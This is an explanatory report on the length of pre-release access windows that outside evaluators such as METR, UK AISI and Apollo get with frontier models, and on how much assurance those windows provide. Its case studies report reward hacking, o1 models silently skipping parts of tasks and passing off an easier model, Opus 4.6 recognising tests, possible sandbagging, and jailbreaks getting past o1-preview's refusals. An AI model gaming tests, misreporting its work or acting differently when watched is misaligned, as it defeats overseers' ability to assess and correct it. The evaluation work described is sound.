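# How long outside evaluators should have with a frontier AI model: the cost to developers and the assurance gained

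## What an external evaluation is and where the trade-off arises

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Before releasing one, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Often they also let an external evaluator, an organisation outside the company, run its own tests. The evaluator can use the model for a limited period, called the access window. Developers, evaluators and regulators have not settled how long that window should be. More time lets the evaluator build better tests and repeat them, but it ties up the developer's staff and may delay the release.

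### Who does the testing, and on what terms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous research. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. METR examines whether developers are on track to lose control of such systems. Donations fund it, and it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter model use. Apollo Research looks for deception by models, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

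The British government has its own testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's account of its first year, lists a wider range of targets: chemical and biological misuse, hacking, effects on people's beliefs, agents that act with little human oversight, and how well a model's safeguards hold up under attack. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

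Developers have mostly given outside evaluators access voluntarily. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes developers' safety policies, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The paper also lists two stronger requirements in law or regulation. An Illinois statute requires a yearly outside audit, and the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers sign by choice to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations.

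According to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), CAISI's May 2026 agreements with the three companies build on earlier voluntary ones and allow testing in classified environments. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date back to 2024.

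METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of which were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Evaluators need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or to get more time with it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access "remains dependent on developer discretion".

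### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR's published report includes a dated log, which makes this evaluation a good example to walk through.

The developer and the evaluator first agree on terms. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it was released. An evaluator also has to limit which of its own staff see confidential information. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes a scheme with six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved get information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. The two sides can settle these terms before the access window opens, since doing so doesn't require a working model, but it does take time from the developer's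 lawyers and security staff.

On 4 November OpenAI gave METR access to an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. The next day it added a second connection that let METR read the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes out on its way to an answer. OpenAI gave no guarantee against keeping copies of what passed through this second connection. UK AISI wants such guarantees to protect the integrity of its tests. A newer checkpoint followed on 7 November, but OpenAI did not tell METR to treat it as final until 11 November, so for the first week METR could not be sure it had the right version.

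METR also needed facts that it could not get by testing and that only the developer's own researchers could provide. On 5 November it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and OpenAI answered the most critical parts on 10 November. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR could not check the answers in the time it had and took them as true.

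Evaluators then have to adapt their tests to the model. METR runs its agents inside a scaffold, software that gives the model a task and tools and feeds the results back. The interface that OpenAI offered for this model didn't let METR request several responses at once, so each action used more tokens. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had ever used. UK AISI tries to do as much as it can before a model arrives, including writing, reviewing and approving its experiments and a draft of the results report. But its staff can tune the final prompts and settings only with the model at hand, so they have to do that work during the access window.

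METR then did the main run, which is mostly automated. The model attempted 170 tasks, nearly all in software and AI research, for which METR had estimates of how long a skilled person would need. METR used the results to calculate the model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

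Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. METR reviewed failed runs and found seven tasks with problems, such as ambiguous instructions or tools that the agent didn't have. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and said that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR then had to repeat any measurements it had made on that checkpoint, and it sent OpenAI its draft report two days after the warning.

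Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. An evaluator who does too little of it may mistake a weakness in the prompt for a weakness in the model. UK AISI's methods include better prompts, different settings, further training on the kind of task in question, bypassing safeguards, and richer scaffolds. METR tried two scaffolds besides its usual one, including one of OpenAI's own. Both seemed to do worse, although METR did not manage a like-for-like comparison during the assessment. Elicitation has the least natural end point of all the steps, and UK AISI writes that it has a long way to go before it could claim to be close to the most a determined user could get out of a model.

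After that, somebody has to read what the model did, because models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for this. METR staff reviewed the 27, judged 14 to be real cases and marked them as failures, which lowered the estimate by about an hour.

With a later model, the same judgement outweighed every other factor. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement. More runs of the same tasks would probably not have closed that gap, but better tasks might, and those take time to build.

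The last step is the developer's review. METR sent OpenAI its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 14 November and published on 19 November. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

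How long an evaluation takes depends on how ambitious its tests are. UK AISI sorts its own tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality assurance and reporting. Tests with hand-made elicitation and some expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model and its safeguards, take one to two weeks before reporting. Full red-teaming can take several weeks, as can studies that compare how well people do a task with and without the model. UK AISI plans to start with the light tier and move up only when something looks worrying. This saves time, but it relies on the light tests catching anything that needs a closer look, and UK AISI calls whether they will an open scientific question.

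In METR's log, OpenAI's work comes in short bursts, when it set up connections, answered the checklist, reported the bug and read the draft. METR did the work during the long stretches in between. Doubling the length of the window therefore may not double the burden on a developer, which depends on how much supervision and support each extra day needs.

### Depth, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of the access a developer can give an evaluator: how far into the model the evaluator can see, how much information the developer shares, and how much time the evaluator has.

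The first aspect has three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its responses, sometimes including the reasoning traces. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see a limited part of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and train the model further on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and change the model's internal computations and fully control any further training. All the access METR had to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts as black-box on this scale, including the early checkpoints and reasoning traces.

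The second aspect is information about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, and the developer's own test results and safeguards. It ranges from bare assertions, which are mostly what METR's checklist produced, to full internal reports and transcripts.

A developer can trade these against each other to some extent. An evaluator who can see next-word probabilities gets less noisy results and needs fewer samples, so deeper access can partly make up for a short window. Extra documents, however, are of little use if nobody has time to read them. Charnock and colleagues do not think that one aspect can replace another. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, which is very hard to find with black-box access even for an evaluator who has the full training data. If that is right, extra weeks of prompting will do little to uncover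 this kind of flaw.

### The trade-off

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with about three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. They can use basic prompting and public benchmarks, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. A longer window makes all of this possible, but the developer then bears "the operational costs of providing access for a longer period of time". In return, the developer gets more assurance, meaning justified confidence that the model lacks a dangerous property, given the tests done.

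Charnock and colleagues' argument assumes that the number of evaluators stays constant, so that longer access means more expert hours. Four people can do 40 person-days of work in ten days and 80 in twenty. Eight people could also do 80 person-days of work in ten days, but they could not make the developer answer its checklist any sooner. An organization evaluating several models at once may spread the same four people more thinly when the window grows, in which case the longer window adds calendar days but little extra work.

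The paper also suggests that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the costs, since companies often take part in outside assessments that no law requires. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a developer that volunteers a week of access has shown only that one week is worthwhile to it, not whether a fourth would be.

There are really four claims here, and they need different kinds of evidence.

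- **Longer access raises assurance.** The main danger in a short evaluation is a false negative, a result that finds nothing although the dangerous property is there. Extra time helps if evaluators spend it on work that could reveal the property, and if their access allows them to reveal it at all.
- **Longer access burdens the developer.** The oversight burden consists of the staff time, computing and security work that go into supporting and supervising outsiders. Charnock and colleagues expect it to grow with the window but put no figure on it.
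- **Longer access delays the release.** The paper says only that it "may". A developer loses days if the evaluation is the last thing to finish, and none if other preparations take longer anyway. There is a related problem for the evaluator, since a model can change so much over a month that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.
- **Longer access strengthens trust.** The reasoning is that independent testers with adequate time can confirm a developer's safety claims, and that regulators, customers and the public will believe those claims more readily as a result. This is a claim about what people believe, and no amount of good testing establishes it by itself. Most people may never learn how long an evaluator had.

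## How long evaluators have had

Published figures for the length of an evaluation are hard to compare, because developers and evaluators count different things. "Length of access" can mean any of the following:

- calendar days from first access to the end of testing, weekends included
- working days on which the evaluator's staff tested the model
- staff hours, which depend on how many people did the testing
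- the number of runs, or attempts at a task, that the developer's usage limits allow
- days from first access to the model's release, including any after testing has stopped
- days with the version that the developer went on to release

Outside evaluators had 12, eight, seven or three days with Claude Opus 4.6, depending on which evaluator and which days one counts. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February 2026 and describes the outside tests in its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release. Apollo Research received an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January, 12 calendar days and eight working days before the release, and another the following Monday. But Apollo stopped after preliminary tests, and miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that its real testing time was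 shorter than the 12 days. UK AISI tested an early snapshot for three working days, and CAISI had one week to test the model for biological risks.

These figures don't include the number of people working, which can matter more than the number of days. In its own biology trial of Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave twenty molecular biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours each over three days. Some used the model and the rest had only the internet. That allowed up to 400 hours of expert work in three days, compared with about 24 for a single tester working ordinary hours. Google DeepMind's outside testers for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 also worked different hours, with some groups working full-time and others one to three days a week.

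Usage limits can reduce how much testing evaluators do in a given window. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that researchers often share a single, rate-limited connection to the model with other testers. They soon reach the cap and cannot run large evaluations before the release. If five organisations shared such a connection equally for ten days, each could do only as many runs as it could have done alone in two. For comparison, Anthropic's in-house audit of Opus 4.6 consisted of about 2,400 automated investigations. Evaluators rarely publish their usage caps, so a reported ten-day window may have allowed much less testing than its length suggests.

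The last item on the list, time with the final version, tends to conflict with the others. If the release date is fixed, a longer test has to start earlier, on a less finished model. UK AISI spent its three days on an early snapshot and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots, including the final one, but ran its red-teaming and its trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot because they take longer.

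### The disclosed windows

miclchen's compilation collects the durations that developers and evaluators have made public. It is useful for finding the original documents, but less so as evidence in its own right. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and the page asks readers who need verified information to go to the originals. It does contain slips. It credits to "Stein et al." a sentence that appears word for word in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues. It also starts METR's work on OpenAI's o1 models on 28 August 2024, although OpenAI's *o1 system card* records that METR received an early version of o1-preview two days before that.

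The table below uses first-hand documents where they give a figure. These are the o1 card, the two Anthropic system cards, including the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, and what METR has published about its own evaluations. Rows that cite only miclchen rely on quotations in that compilation and are less certain.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
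| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | No access period; recruiting began about 7 months before release | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Individual experts | About 2.5 months before release (inferred) | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days; 14 counting from an earlier version | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoint, a week before release | METR |
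| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access 4 weeks before release | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | A week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks; 10 days from first access to draft report | METR |
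| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days, early snapshot | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days, early snapshot | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, two checkpoints | miclchen |
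| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Final checkpoint; no duration given | METR |

Several rows show the problem of units again. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI put METR's work at 15 days and METR put it at three weeks. Both would be right if OpenAI was counting working days, but this isn't clear from either quotation. Charnock and colleagues give one week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their main text and less than a week in a footnote. UK AISI got that model on 22 September 2025, seven days before its release, and presumably had to stop testing before the release to write up its results.

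METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the measurements behind its conclusions come from the last week at most. Because of the possible bug in the final checkpoint, METR collected again all the results it reports for that version.

UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November and tested for eight days, so it finished about four days before the release on 24 November. If an evaluator reports a serious problem that late, the developer has very little time to fix it without postponing the launch.

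The longest period in the table for a single evaluator is the four weeks between METR's first access to GPT-5 and the model's release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) likewise says that outside testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. None of the evaluators in the table is known to have worked for the Code of Practice's 20 business days. METR may have had GPT-5 for about that long, if its access lasted until the release, but it reported three weeks of work.

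### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

The idea that testing time has collapsed comes largely from a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025. It drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. GPT-4, by comparison, had six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some testers of the newer models had less than a week, and one who was still testing for OpenAI called this "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

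The Decoder's summary includes two further complaints. OpenAI had promised specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. These tests need custom data and further training of the model. Testers also often worked on checkpoints that OpenAI was still developing, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

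OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also pointed out that there was no agreed standard for how much further training a tester should do.

Automation frees up days by making test runs faster, but it saves much less time when an evaluator has to design a new test or read what the model did.

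OpenAI's results from seven months earlier are evidence against its claim about checkpoints. For the o1 system card, OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1-preview on hacking puzzles, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each puzzle, that version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level puzzles, while the final version solved 43.0%. On professional puzzles the rate rose from 2.5% to 7.3%. OpenAI still rated the cybersecurity risk as low, so the change didn't affect its decision, but a gap like that could matter for a model close to a danger threshold.

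The difference isn't always so large. When Anthropic compared the snapshot of Opus 4.5 that UK AISI had tested with the released model, it found somewhat fewer needless refusals and somewhat more remarks about being in a test, but no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage. Whether a checkpoint is close enough to the released model seems to depend on the property being tested, and the evaluator usually finds out afterwards, if at all.

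A bigger problem with the headline comparison is that its two numbers measure different things, so nobody can calculate from them how much an evaluator's time has shrunk. Six months is about how long OpenAI's whole testing effort for GPT-4 lasted, while "days" is how long particular testers had with the newer models. According to the passage of the GPT-4 system card that miclchen quotes, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the release, but the compilation gives no figure for how long any of them had the model. METR had two to three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, which came out five days after the Financial Times report. The eight sources may well have been right about their own teams, since a developer can give one group three weeks and another three days.

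### Whether windows are getting shorter

Following the same kind of tester with the same developer is a fairer way to look for a trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose for most of the period. It had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, two to three weeks with o3 and o4-mini in April, and three weeks with GPT-5 in August, but then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the o1 count starts from the earlier version, the first figure becomes 14 days and the rise is less steep, but there is still no steady decline.

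More time came with better access in other respects. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer for its article *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access to GPT-5, together with improved methods, had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. The later drop to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is hard to interpret, because METR judged that model a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, and such a model arguably needs less testing.

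UK AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. CAISI had one week with each of the two Opus models.

The figures do fall for OpenAI's red-teaming programmes, in which many individual experts probe successive snapshots of a model. About seven months passed between the first recruitment of testers for GPT-4 and the model's release. GPT-4o's testers had access for about two and a half months before release, and o1's started in early August 2024, five or six weeks before launch. This is probably the best support for the Financial Times' sources, but it covers only three models, and the GPT-4 figure includes time spent on recruiting.

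METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no METR evaluations between the March 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude and the August 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o, which came nearly three months after OpenAI released that model. For METR, at least, the short windows of late 2024 followed a gap of more than a year in published evaluations, which suggests another reason not to treat 2023 as a high point for outside evaluation.

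In the most recent testimony, from July 2026, some anonymous testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article does not link the claim to particular models, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, testers know how long they had, and most of them have no other way to make it public. Their claim is consistent with the two 2026 testing windows whose full length is known, UK AISI's three working days and SecureBio's eight days. Those windows don't confirm it, because the table has no earlier window of several weeks for either organisation.

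Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited connections because access is voluntary. Companies are letting outsiders use private models, Chan said, and "you have to stay on their good side". This explains why evaluators have little leverage to demand more time, but it doesn't explain as well any reduction in that time, because access was just as voluntary when METR got three weeks with GPT-5. Faster releases and higher computing costs, which Axios also reports, are more likely causes.

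Missing figures make any trend uncertain. The compilation includes only models with a disclosed duration, and miclchen warns that many others had outside testing of unknown length. It isn't obvious which way this biases the sample, because developers have a reason to publish only long windows, while evaluators have a reason to report short ones as a limitation of their work. METR, for example, described its work on o3 as taking "only three weeks". Disclosure has also become less complete in some cases. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, contains no dates of access.

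The evidence shows that specialist evaluators have mostly had between a few days and three weeks with a model since late 2024. It doesn't support the claim that their time has declined steadily since 2023. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues similarly noted longer time frames in some recent evaluations but wrote that evaluators still get "days rather than weeks".

Time per model may also be the wrong measure when models come out so often. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 just over ten weeks after that. UK AISI tested all three, so when it had three days with Opus 4.6, it could compare the results with those from both predecessors. An evaluator can reuse much of its earlier work in this situation, so a short third window limits it less than a short first one would. Some outside testing now also happens separately from any release. METR staff spent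 three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI. A count of days before launch leaves out that time.

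## What extra time adds to assurance, and what it cannot add

Assurance is the justified confidence that testing provides. Safety is a fact about the model that testing doesn't change, and trust is what people believe about the model, with or without good reason. A harmless model that nobody has tested is safe but comes with no assurance. If a dangerous model passes a week of careful testing, which can happen, its evaluators will have good reason to believe it is safe even though it isn't.

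Outside evaluations can give more or less assurance, but UK AISI considers the science too young for them to certify a system as safe. It says they provide a snapshot of the system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities are what it calls rule-out tests. If a model scores below the threshold on such a test, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the capability. A score above the threshold means the test can no longer rule out that the model is dangerous, but doesn't prove that it is. Much of Anthropic's assurance therefore comes from low scores. But a model can also score low because a tool broke, the prompt was poor, or the model was holding back. Extra time is valuable largely because it lets evaluators rule out those other explanations.

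### More runs of the same tests

The simplest way to use extra days is to repeat the tests. Suppose an evaluator can do 60 runs a day, or 300 in five business days and 1,200 in twenty. If the model succeeds at a rate p over n independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate (roughly, how far it typically falls from the true one) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a success rate of 50%, this is 2.9 percentage points after 300 runs and 1.4 after 1,200. Quadrupling the runs only halves the error, so halving it again would take 80 business days in total.

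Extra runs reduce uncertainty faster when the evaluator is watching for something that should never happen, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring. If the true rate of the event is q, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a bad event, the bound is about 1%, and after 1,200 it is about 0.25%.

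Even a 0.25% rate of bad events is high for a widely used model, since it would allow 2,500 in a million uses. If an event happens once in 100,000 runs, an evaluator with 1,200 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

Repetition matters most for the slow tests, which evaluators have the least time to repeat. UK AISI's expert red-teamers usually try each scenario only once. At 95% confidence, one attempt without a bad result rules out only failure rates above 95%, and three such attempts rule out only those above 63%.

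These formulas also assume independent runs, but runs of the same task are usually correlated, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Suppose the evaluator has 60 tasks, runs each once a day, and finds a correlation ρ of 0.5 between runs of the same task. With m runs per task, the effective number of runs is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The 300 runs after 5 days are then equivalent to 100 independent runs, and the 1,200 after 20 days to only 114. The fifteen extra days cut the standard error from 5.0 points to 4.7. If the evaluator had used the time to collect 240 tasks and run each five times, the 1,200 runs would have been equivalent to 400 independent ones.

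METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much an estimate depends on having enough informative tasks. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its estimate was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded those attempts instead, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

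### Faulty runs, elicitation and the o1-preview case

More runs reduce random error but not systematic error. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of runs, and half of its failures come from set-up faults that a determined user could fix. If the agent would have succeeded in those runs without the faults, its real success rate is 70%. After 1,200 runs, the evaluator would still report 40%, give or take three points.

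METR ran into this problem in 2024, when it had two weeks to test o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. According to o1-preview's system card, by OpenAI (2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release.

METR gave the models multi-step tasks in virtual computer environments. With a basic scaffold, both models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and o1-preview did worse than the public models. Yet both seemed better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and proposing corrections. This mismatch suggested that the scaffold was limiting their performance.

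METR then adapted the scaffold so that the o1 models advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on the same tasks. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so they suited o1-preview in particular. The adapted agent also made non-trivial progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks. Its performance was somewhat below that of the best public model, but a slow connection to o1-preview made the comparison imprecise.

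When access ended, many faults were still unresolved, and METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do. The models reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits of o1-preview. METR expected more compute per task, or a little further training, to raise the scores again.

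METR had therefore shown that o1-preview could do at least as well as the best public agent. Such a lower bound can reveal a danger, but assurance requires an upper bound on what the model can do. OpenAI rated o1-preview as low risk for autonomy after its own tests. Nothing in the system card suggests that another month would have led METR to overturn this rating, but it might have allowed METR to confirm the rating independently, which METR could not do in the time it had.

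Faults can also make a model look more capable than it is. In OpenAI's own tests of autonomy, the automatic grader occasionally passed the o1 models on some of the main tasks. OpenAI's staff read those runs and found that the models had left out major parts of the job without saying so, in several cases by substituting an easier model for the one they were supposed to load. METR warns in its guide to autonomy evaluations that evaluators can also overestimate a model by dismissing genuine failures as technical faults. Someone has to read the runs to catch either error, and that takes longer the more runs there are.

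No evaluator seems to have published a measurement of how much extra ability a further week of elicitation typically uncovers. The o1-preview result comes closest, but it is a before-and-after comparison within one short window. Extra work sometimes gains nothing, since two alternative scaffolds that METR tried on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to do worse than METR's usual one.

Some of the gain comes from computing power instead of working days. The flyingpenguin blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* describes a UK AISI evaluation from June 2026 in which models completed harder tasks when they had more tokens and more attempts. The post is polemical and its account is second-hand, but simple arithmetic also shows why more attempts help. A model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts will succeed at least once in 12 independent attempts 46% of the time. An evaluator with a large enough budget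 could discover such a success in a day, while one with a tight usage cap might need weeks.

Elicitation also requires more tasks. An evaluator who adjusts the prompt on the same tasks that produce the final score will overestimate the model's capabilities, so UK AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing.

### New tests and the Opus 4.6 case

Repeating a test does not help once it is saturated, meaning that the model scores too well for the test to rule a capability out. A model reaches Anthropic's higher threshold for weapons capabilities if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, the automated biology tests for this threshold were largely saturated, so Anthropic relied on expert red-teaming and trials with human participants instead. For AI research, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores above which Anthropic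 could no longer rule out the next level of capability, so Anthropic based its judgement mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its own employees.

Evaluators in this position need harder tests, which can be expensive as well as slow to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A longer access window wouldn't reduce that cost, and a well-funded evaluator could build much of the test before the window opened.

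Apollo Research's work on Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of an evaluator running out of time to build new tests. Apollo received its first checkpoint 12 days before the release, and after preliminary testing it concluded that it needed further experiments. According to the system card passage that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected these to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, so it gave no formal assessment of the model "at this stage".

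According to the LessWrong post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Apollo could not get meaningful results because the model was too aware of being tested. This is a critic's paraphrase, but it fits a passage from Anthropic's system card that appears in another post, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*. In that passage, Anthropic writes that internal and external analysis suggests the model can often tell tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so.

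The critic complains that a result which should have raised an alarm became a procedural footnote. The complaint is fair in that Anthropic got very little assurance from Apollo, but Apollo's decision is not evidence that Opus 4.6 is deceptive. If Apollo had run its existing tests in full and reported that the model passed, the system card would have looked more reassuring, but readers would have had hardly any more reason for confidence.

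This is also the best single piece of evidence that a longer window would sometimes help, since Apollo gave the time needed as its reason for stopping. But Apollo didn't say how long it would have needed, and twenty business days might not be enough to design an experiment that a test-aware model can't recognise.

### A second checkpoint

With enough time, an evaluator can test two versions of a model and see whether the differences matter. Each version then gets only half the runs, and the errors of the two measurements combine. Splitting 300 runs equally gives a standard error of 5.8 points for the difference between two success rates near 50%, so the evaluator could reliably detect only a gap of more than about 11 points. With 1,200 runs, the evaluator could reliably detect a gap of about 6 points.

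On professional hacking puzzles, for example, the near-final version of o1-preview scored 2.5% and the final one 7.3%. A gap of this size would fall just short of statistical significance with 150 independent runs on each version, but would be clearly significant with 600.

Evaluators can save time by reusing what they learned from an earlier version of a model when they test a later one. Human testers of o1-preview used earlier versions to write most of their jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI then ran the same prompts against the released model, which resisted them better in most categories. Replaying old attacks is quick, but it can't reveal an attack that works only on the new version. Automated methods that kept adapting their attacks still got past o1-preview's refusals more than half the time.

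### What a clean result is worth

These gains all raise the detection probability, the chance that an evaluation finds a dangerous property if the model has it. Nobody has measured how this probability grows with time. The following curve is an assumption that serves to make the reasoning concrete:

D(T) = 1 − e^(−0.08T)

Here T is the number of business days. Under the formula, each day brings the same chance, a little under 8%, of finding a danger not yet found. The detection probability is 33% after five days and 80% after twenty.

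To turn this into assurance, one also needs a prior, the probability that the model was dangerous before anyone tested it. Call it π, and assume that a harmless model always passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is dangerous after a clean result is

π(1 − D) / (π(1 − D) + 1 − π)

If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 5%, a clean result lowers it to 3.4% after five days of testing and to about 1% after twenty.

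The table below adds a second case, in which half of all dangerous properties are undetectable with the evaluator's methods, however long testing lasts. This halves the probability of detection at every length of testing.

| Business days | Detection probability | Remaining risk | Detection probability if half is out of reach | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 3.4% | 16% | 4.2% |
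| 10 | 55% | 2.3% | 28% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 80% | 1.1% | 40% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 96% | 0.2% | 48% | 2.7% |

Returns diminish even though each day is equally productive, because a later day only helps if all the earlier ones missed the danger. The first day raises the probability of detection by 7.7 percentage points and the twentieth by 1.7. In practice, returns probably fall faster than this, since sensible evaluators try their most promising ideas first.

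The first few days may be an exception. If an evaluator needs three days to set up connections and fix broken tools, a five-day window leaves only two days for testing, and the probability of detection drops from 33% to 15%. With a twenty-day window, it drops only from 80% to 74%. For evaluators who have had less than a week, the next few days could therefore be worth more than the curve implies.

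The assurance an evaluation provides depends as much on how likely the model was to be dangerous beforehand as on how long evaluators have. If that chance was 50%, it would still be 17% after twenty days of testing that found nothing dangerous. The same evaluation can therefore provide plenty of assurance for a minor update but far too little for a much more capable model.

In the second case, extra time alone cannot reduce the risk below 2.6%. Ten days with methods that could reveal any danger would leave less risk than unlimited time with methods that miss half of all dangers. The value of extra weeks therefore depends on what share of dangers the methods cannot reveal.

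### Models that recognise tests

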